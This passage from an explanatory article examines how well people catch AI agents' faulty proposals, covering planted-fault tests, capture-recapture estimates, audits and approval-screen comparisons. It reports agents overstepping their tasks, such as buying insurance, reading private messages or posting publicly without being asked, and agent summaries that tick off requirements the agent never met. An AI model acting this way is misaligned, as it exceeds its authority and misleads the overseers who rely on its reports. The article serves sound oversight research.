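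Some of the faults are also debatable. An editor might reasonably keep a sentence about Anne Frank's diary in a summary for her museum, even if the instructions asked only for new findings. Someone who accepted that draft may have noticed the sentence and liked it. The council draft says the motion passed unanimously, but the minutes record only that it carried. The researchers apparently didn't plant this error, and they compared people's feedback with the planted errors, so someone who caught it might have received no credit.

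Each type of error appeared in only one task, so the experiment can't show whether missing steps are harder to notice than incorrect ones. People's accuracy differed reliably between every pair of tasks, and these differences were larger than most of the differences between the groups. As in the programming experiment, different tasks and faults could have changed the overall rate considerably.

### Mistakes an agent really made

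In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used natural errors instead of planted ones. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and keeps a detailed record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Natural errors like this one can be hard to catch. The agent visited relevant pages and did plausible arithmetic, and only one number had no source.

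In the second study, the researchers selected finished runs, some right and some wrong, and tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display had different tasks and only two wrong answers, so the tasks may explain much of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A value swapped into an otherwise correct run is less likely to give that impression, because the steps around it no longer fit.

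In the third study, the researchers improved the checklist and compared it with the ordinary record, this time balancing the tasks between the two displays. People judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the improved checklist. The published averages for people's confidence let readers work out how many decisions of each kind they made.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
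|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Improved checklist | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |

The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The whole improvement came from two fewer false rejections, which could easily be chance. With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist repeated the agent's own account of what it had done, so a requirement could have a green tick even when the agent had failed to meet it.

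These catch rates aren't far from the overall rate for silent defects in the programming experiment, but that is weak evidence that planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch, because the people, tasks and time limits were all different. In the third study, half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew their only job was to judge them. An engineer who is also trying to restore payments would have less time to investigate each proposal.

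### Actions nobody asked for

When a faulty proposal is an action that exceeds the agent's authority, people may not see it as a fault, depending on which action is chosen. The 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had no professional background in software. Each supervised a personal assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those goals.

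When people had to approve every action, they blocked 60% of the overreach and about 6% of the required actions. For five of the seven unrequested actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, between 32% and 35% of people approved. Only 21% allowed the agent to post publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that call, people blocked 68% of the overreach.

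The call went beyond the instructions, but it was free and might have been useful, so many of the people who approved it were probably happy for the agent to make it rather than careless. The catch rate therefore depends on both whether people noticed that an action went beyond the task and whether they minded. Similarly, if the agent at the shop proposed to pause payments in a second region as a precaution, an engineer might know that nobody had asked for this and still think it was wise.

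People also approved the same overreaching actions at different rates under different approval systems. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. People approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group first set rules to allow, forbid or be asked each time about types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Most chose to be asked. When the agent did ask about an overreaching action, people in this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had to decide on every action.

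The reason for that difference isn't clear. People in the third group saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them, and the researcher recruited some of these people later, without random assignment. But the group was more likely to approve each of the seven actions, so a different mix of prompts can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the agent was already under control.

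The shop's testers should show engineers the written limits on the agent's task. Approving a change in Asia is clearly a miss if the instructions were "fix checkout in Europe and change nothing elsewhere". If they were only "fix checkout", the testers may be measuring how much freedom the engineer is willing to give the agent.

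## Estimating the catch rate on real errors

None of these experiments measures how often the shop's own engineers catch its own agent's errors, which is the figure the shop needs. The shop knows exactly how many planted faults its engineers miss, but not how many natural errors, because a bad fix that an engineer approves may do no visible damage for weeks. To estimate the natural catch rate from the planted one, testers have to assume something about how the two kinds of error differ.

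### The seeding estimator

The oldest method assumes that engineers catch planted and real errors equally often. Software engineers credit it to Harlan Mills of IBM. *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017) dates his technical report *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* to July 1970. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 study for the US Air Force, compares the method to a wildlife survey in which biologists release a known number of marked fish into a lake and later catch a sample. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the sample will contain about the same fraction of the lake's marked fish as of its unmarked fish.

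Let *S* be the number of planted faults, *v* the number of those that the engineers catch, and *n* the number of natural errors they catch. The estimated total of natural errors is

*N* = *n* × *S* ÷ *v*.

Suppose the shop's testers show engineers 20 planted faults over a few months, and the engineers reject 15. In the same months, they reject six ordinary proposals that turn out to be faulty. The estimated total is 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8 natural errors, so an estimated two got through.

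If the engineers catch natural errors at only half the rate they catch planted ones, 37.5% instead of 75%, then the six they caught came from a total of 6 ÷ 0.375 = 16, and ten got through. The estimate based on 75% would be wrong because it assumes engineers are as likely to catch a natural error as a planted one. The shop's records wouldn't reveal the mistake, since six catches are consistent with a total of either 8 or 16.

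*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) states the same condition and adds that, in practice, the model is used to check the experts who test code for security. That check needs only their score on the planted faults, 15 out of 20. Problems arise when someone treats that 75% as the catch rate for all faults. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, tells students that this requires assuming the planted faults are representative.

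The estimate is also rough because only 20 faults were planted. The engineers' true catch rate on planted faults could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and that uncertainty alone means the estimated total could be anywhere from about 7 to 11.

A variant of the method needs no planted faults. Two engineers review the same proposals separately, and the errors that one of them finds serve as the marked fish. If the first engineer catches 12 faulty proposals, the second catches 10, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, and the first engineer's estimated catch rate is 80%. But if another six errors were too subtle for either engineer, the total is those six plus the 14 they found between them, or 20, and the first engineer's catch rate is only 60%.

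The Air Force study warns that the estimated number of errors will be too low if reviewers find only the easier ones, because the estimate then covers only easy errors. It also explains that reviewers who search in different ways will have fewer finds in common, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is also imprecise when the overlap is small. When two reviewers find 25 errors each and four of them are the same, the study's estimate is 156 errors, with a 90% range from 88 to 328.

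Testers should at least record which errors each engineer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods that need only the totals, but by its account, the estimates should be more precise when testers know which errors more than one engineer found.

### Reweighting by type

The catch rates on planted and natural faults may differ only because the mix of fault types differs, and testers can correct for that with arithmetic. Suppose the shop's latest test used three types of fault.

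| Type of fault | Catch rate when planted | Share of planted faults | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong service | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Missing pause in payments | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The overall catch rate in the test was

0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 59%.

With the natural shares instead, it becomes

0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 38%.

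The engineers catch each type of mistake as often as before. The estimated catch rate falls by 21 points because the agent's most common mistake is the one they catch least often.

To do this, the shop has to know the natural mix of errors. The proposals its engineers rejected are the most convenient source, but they are misleading. Out of 100 natural errors, the engineers would catch 16 that involve the wrong service, 10 missing pauses and 12 with out-of-date evidence. If the testers took the mix from those 38 rejected proposals, out-of-date evidence would make up 32% of it instead of 60%, and the reweighted catch rate would be 53% instead of 38%.

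They can undo this bias by dividing the catches of each type by that type's planted catch rate. For out-of-date evidence, 12 ÷ 0.2 gives an estimate of 60 real errors. This is Mills's formula applied to each type separately, and much the same method appears in the Air Force study, with categories of difficulty. The shop's estimate of a type's share is least precise for the type the engineers catch least often. In one of the study's worked examples, the program has 200 hard errors but the second reviewer finds none of them, so the formula gives no estimate for that category.

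### Types that nobody planted

Some natural errors will be of types the testers never thought of. If these make up 10% of the total, and the other 90% have the mix above, the known types contribute 0.9 × 38%, or about 34 percentage points, to the overall catch rate. The engineers might catch none or all of the remaining errors, so the overall rate lies between about 34% and 44%.

The 10% itself has to be estimated. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how likely the next animal they find is to belong to a new species. A standard estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If the shop has verified 40 natural errors, and four of them are the only examples of their type, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about 10%.

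That works only if the 40 are roughly a random sample of all the agent's errors. If they are errors that somebody happened to notice, they won't include any of the types that nobody notices. *PROBE* (2026) has the same limitation with software. It uses the order in which maintainers fixed 2,445 bugs to estimate how many they will eventually fix, but it can't count bugs that nobody ever fixes.

### When planted faults are easier within a type

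Reweighting changes how much each error type counts, but it still relies on the catch rate for planted errors of that type. Suppose the engineers catch natural errors less often than planted ones in all three types: 60% instead of 80% for the wrong service, 40% instead of 50% for missing pauses, and 10% instead of 20% for out-of-date evidence. The catch rate for natural errors is then 26%, so the reweighted figure of 38% is still too high.

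For each type, let *P* be its share of planted faults, *N* now its share of natural errors, *c* the planted catch rate and *r* the natural one. Then

planted rate − natural rate = Σ (*P* − *N*)*c* + Σ *N*(*c* − *r*).

In the example, reweighting removes only the 21 points of the 33-point gap that come from the mix. The other 12 remain because the planted faults are easier to catch.

There is good reason to expect real and planted errors of the same type to be caught at somewhat different rates. In the chip-design comparison in *RTLReviewBench*, models missed natural errors three times as often as errors introduced by mutating the same designs. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* directly tested the assumption that real and planted errors do not differ. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that all did the same job and made 408 versions, each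 with one planted error. They then measured how long each error took to cause a failure.

Planted and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard to find, and the paper cites this as support for treating them as roughly equally hard overall. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, so an average for "out-of-date evidence" would depend on which examples the testers planted. The experiment measured difficulty by running the programs, so it provides little evidence about whether a convincing explanation would mislead a human reader. Planting an error occasionally corrected a natural one, which is another reason to run the altered proposal before using it.

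Narrower types would help a little. The testers could separate old logs that show a plausible database problem from those that show nothing unusual, since the agent probably makes its mistakes with the plausible ones. But each new type needs enough planted faults of its own, and the testers can never be sure that the types are narrow enough.

### Auditing a sample of approvals

The shop can find out more by checking a random sample of what its engineers approved. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 proposals in a year and the engineers reject 60. Investigation shows that 12 of those were really faulty. The testers then pick 200 of the 940 approved proposals at random and give them to an expert with plenty of time, who finds errors in six. That is 3%, which suggests about 28 missed errors among all 940. The natural catch rate is therefore about

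12 ÷ (12 + 28) = 30%.

This estimate doesn't depend on planted faults, but it is imprecise because it rests on only six missed errors. The true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%, so the audit rules out the original 59% but not the reweighted 38%.

The two methods are more useful together because the audit can be used to correct the test's predictions. The audit suggests that engineers catch natural errors about 0.8 times as often as the reweighted test predicts (30 ÷ 38). If next year's planted faults give a reweighted rate of 50%, the shop can multiply by 0.8 to estimate a catch rate of about 40% for natural errors. The factor is as uncertain as the audit behind it, so the shop should repeat the audit and pool the results. With enough audited errors, it could work out a separate factor for each type of error.

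If the expert overlooks errors, the engineers' estimated catch rate will be too high, because the missed errors aren't counted in the total. The testers can check for this by slipping a few planted faults into the audit too.

### How many trials?

To measure a catch rate *c* to within a margin *h*, with the usual 95% confidence, testers need about

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *h*²

independent trials. For a rate near 38% and a margin of 10 points either way, that is 91. At two planted faults a week, the test would take 46 weeks, or most of a year. A margin of five points would need four times as many trials and about three and a half years.

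Even 91 trials are too few to estimate individual catch rates well, since ten engineers would get only about nine each. Someone with a true catch rate of 38% could easily catch just one of the nine, or as many as six.

Reweighting makes the result even less precise. If the 91 faults follow the original mix, only about 18 have out-of-date evidence, but that type counts for 60% of the reweighted score. The margin of error on the 38% estimate grows to about 12 points. If the testers plant the types in their natural proportions from the start, the margin shrinks to about nine points. Testers who know that one type is both common and poorly measured should plant more of it.

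### How planted faults change what engineers expect

The testers could finish sooner by planting more faults each week, but the higher share of faulty proposals would change the engineers' behaviour. The shop's engineers see about 19 proposals a week (1,000 a year), of which about one (5%) is faulty. Two planted faults a week raise the faulty share to about 14%. Ten a week would finish the test in just over two months but raise the share to more than a third.

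People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

The main cause seems to be a change in how readily people say that they have seen the target. Psychologists separate this from sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else. For an approver, sensitivity is

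*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An engineer who catches 70% of faults and rejects 10% of correct proposals has a *d′* of 1.8. If faults become rare and the same engineer grows more reluctant to object, the false rejection rate might fall to 3%. With *d′* unchanged, the catch rate would fall to 47%.

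*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. The shift towards reluctance was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

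Planted targets can reverse part of this effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T or O, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. Some sessions included 50 extra displays that always contained a target. When four-fifths of these showed one letter, detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

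If the shop's engineers behave like these students, the tests will make them better at catching the planted types of error but no better at catching natural errors of other types. The true catch rate is then probably closer to the lower limit of 34% than to the upper limit of 44%.

It is less clear whether the extra vigilance is a real improvement. Becker and colleagues found more hits without more false alarms, but false alarms were so rare in their simple task that they couldn't measure sensitivity properly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used a harder task modelled on looking for tumours. Extra trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants were told this. With the more realistic images, hits and false alarms both rose, and there was no convincing evidence of better sensitivity than when two people screened each image.

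Approving an agent's plans probably resembles the harder task, because sound plans often look doubtful. The shop should expect its catch trials to cause some extra false rejections, and should measure them. But neither experiment involved reading a written argument, so we can only guess how large the effect on engineers would be.

When a shop runs catch trials all the time, its measured catch rate includes the effect of the extra vigilance the trials produce. If the testers stop at the end of the year, the engineers will probably catch fewer errors afterwards than the test suggested. Continuing to plant a few faults at a steady rate is safer than relying on one large test.

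### When the agent's model changes

During a year of testing, the vendor may also replace the agent's underlying model several times, which can change the mix of errors. Suppose the old model made 50 errors in 1,000 proposals: 10 with the wrong service, 10 missing pauses and 30 with out-of-date evidence. A new model checks dates better and makes only five errors of the last kind, so the total falls to 25. The engineers are no more careful than before and catch the same share of each type, but they now catch 14 of the 25 errors, or 56%, and miss 11 a year instead of 31. Testers who kept planting faults in the old proportions would still report an overall catch rate of 38%.

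The old fault set could instead be too easy. A better model may explain its remaining mistakes more convincingly, so engineers catch a smaller share of each type. It may also make new kinds of mistakes. And if it is wrong only once in 40 proposals, engineers will expect fewer errors and may check less carefully.

Testers who have recorded results by error type don't have to start again after every model update. They can run the new model on simulated outages, count its errors by type, and apply the existing catch rate for each type to the new mix. This corrects only for the change in the mix, so they should also audit some of the new model's approved proposals before relying on the old factor of 0.8. They should pool results from before and after an update to reach 91 trials only if they are willing to assume that engineers find the two models' errors equally hard to catch.

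### Comparing teams and approval screens

An alternative to making so many corrections is to give up on the absolute figure and use planted faults only for comparisons. A team choosing between two approval screens may only need to know which is better, not how many natural errors engineers catch with each. If planted faults raise the measured catch rate by 20 points on both screens, the difference between the screens stays the same. The comparison works even if planted faults are easier to catch than natural errors, as long as they raise both rates by a similar amount.

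The objection is that they may not. Suppose screen A shows the agent's command in large type, and screen B shows the date beside every piece of evidence.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong service caught | 90% | 70% |
| Missing pause caught | 50% | 50% |
| Out-of-date evidence caught | 10% | 40% |
| Overall, with the planted mix | 62% | 58% |
| Overall, with the natural mix | 34% | 48% |

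Engineers catch four points more of the planted errors with screen A, but they would catch far more of the agent's real errors with screen B. The difference between two screens' catch rates on real errors equals the difference on planted errors minus the difference in the screens' biases, so a small lead on planted errors is weak evidence unless the biases are nearly equal. If the mixes of planted and real errors are a distance *D* apart, each screen's estimated rate can be wrong by up to *D*, and the comparison by up to 2*D*.

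Reporting results by error type solves the problem in this example. If one screen does at least as well as the other on every type, the shop can choose it without estimating the natural mix. If each screen does better on some types, as here, the choice depends on which errors the agent really makes.

Differences within a type are harder to deal with. Screen B might also highlight any mismatch between the command and the explanation. That would expose nearly every value swap but would do little to expose errors by an agent that had consistently confused the two services. The catch rate on planted "wrong service" errors would rise sharply, and no reweighting would show that the improvement didn't apply to natural errors.

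Comparisons between teams have a similar weakness. One team may have had a year of feedback on planted faults while another has had none, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the practised team will be better at catching the specific types of fault in the test. A fairer comparison would use faults that are new to both teams, show them to each team equally often, and report both teams' false rejection rates.

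Comparing two screens also takes more trials than estimating a single catch rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 38% and 48%, the shop would need about 380 planted faults for each screen. At two a week in the live queue, that would take more than seven years, so the shop would have to hold special sessions in which engineers review many proposals at once. Engineers in these sessions would know they are being tested and would see far more faults than usual. The shop could still use the results to choose a screen if the extra attention helps both screens equally, but a screen that helps tired engineers notice a rare error might show no advantage in these sessions.
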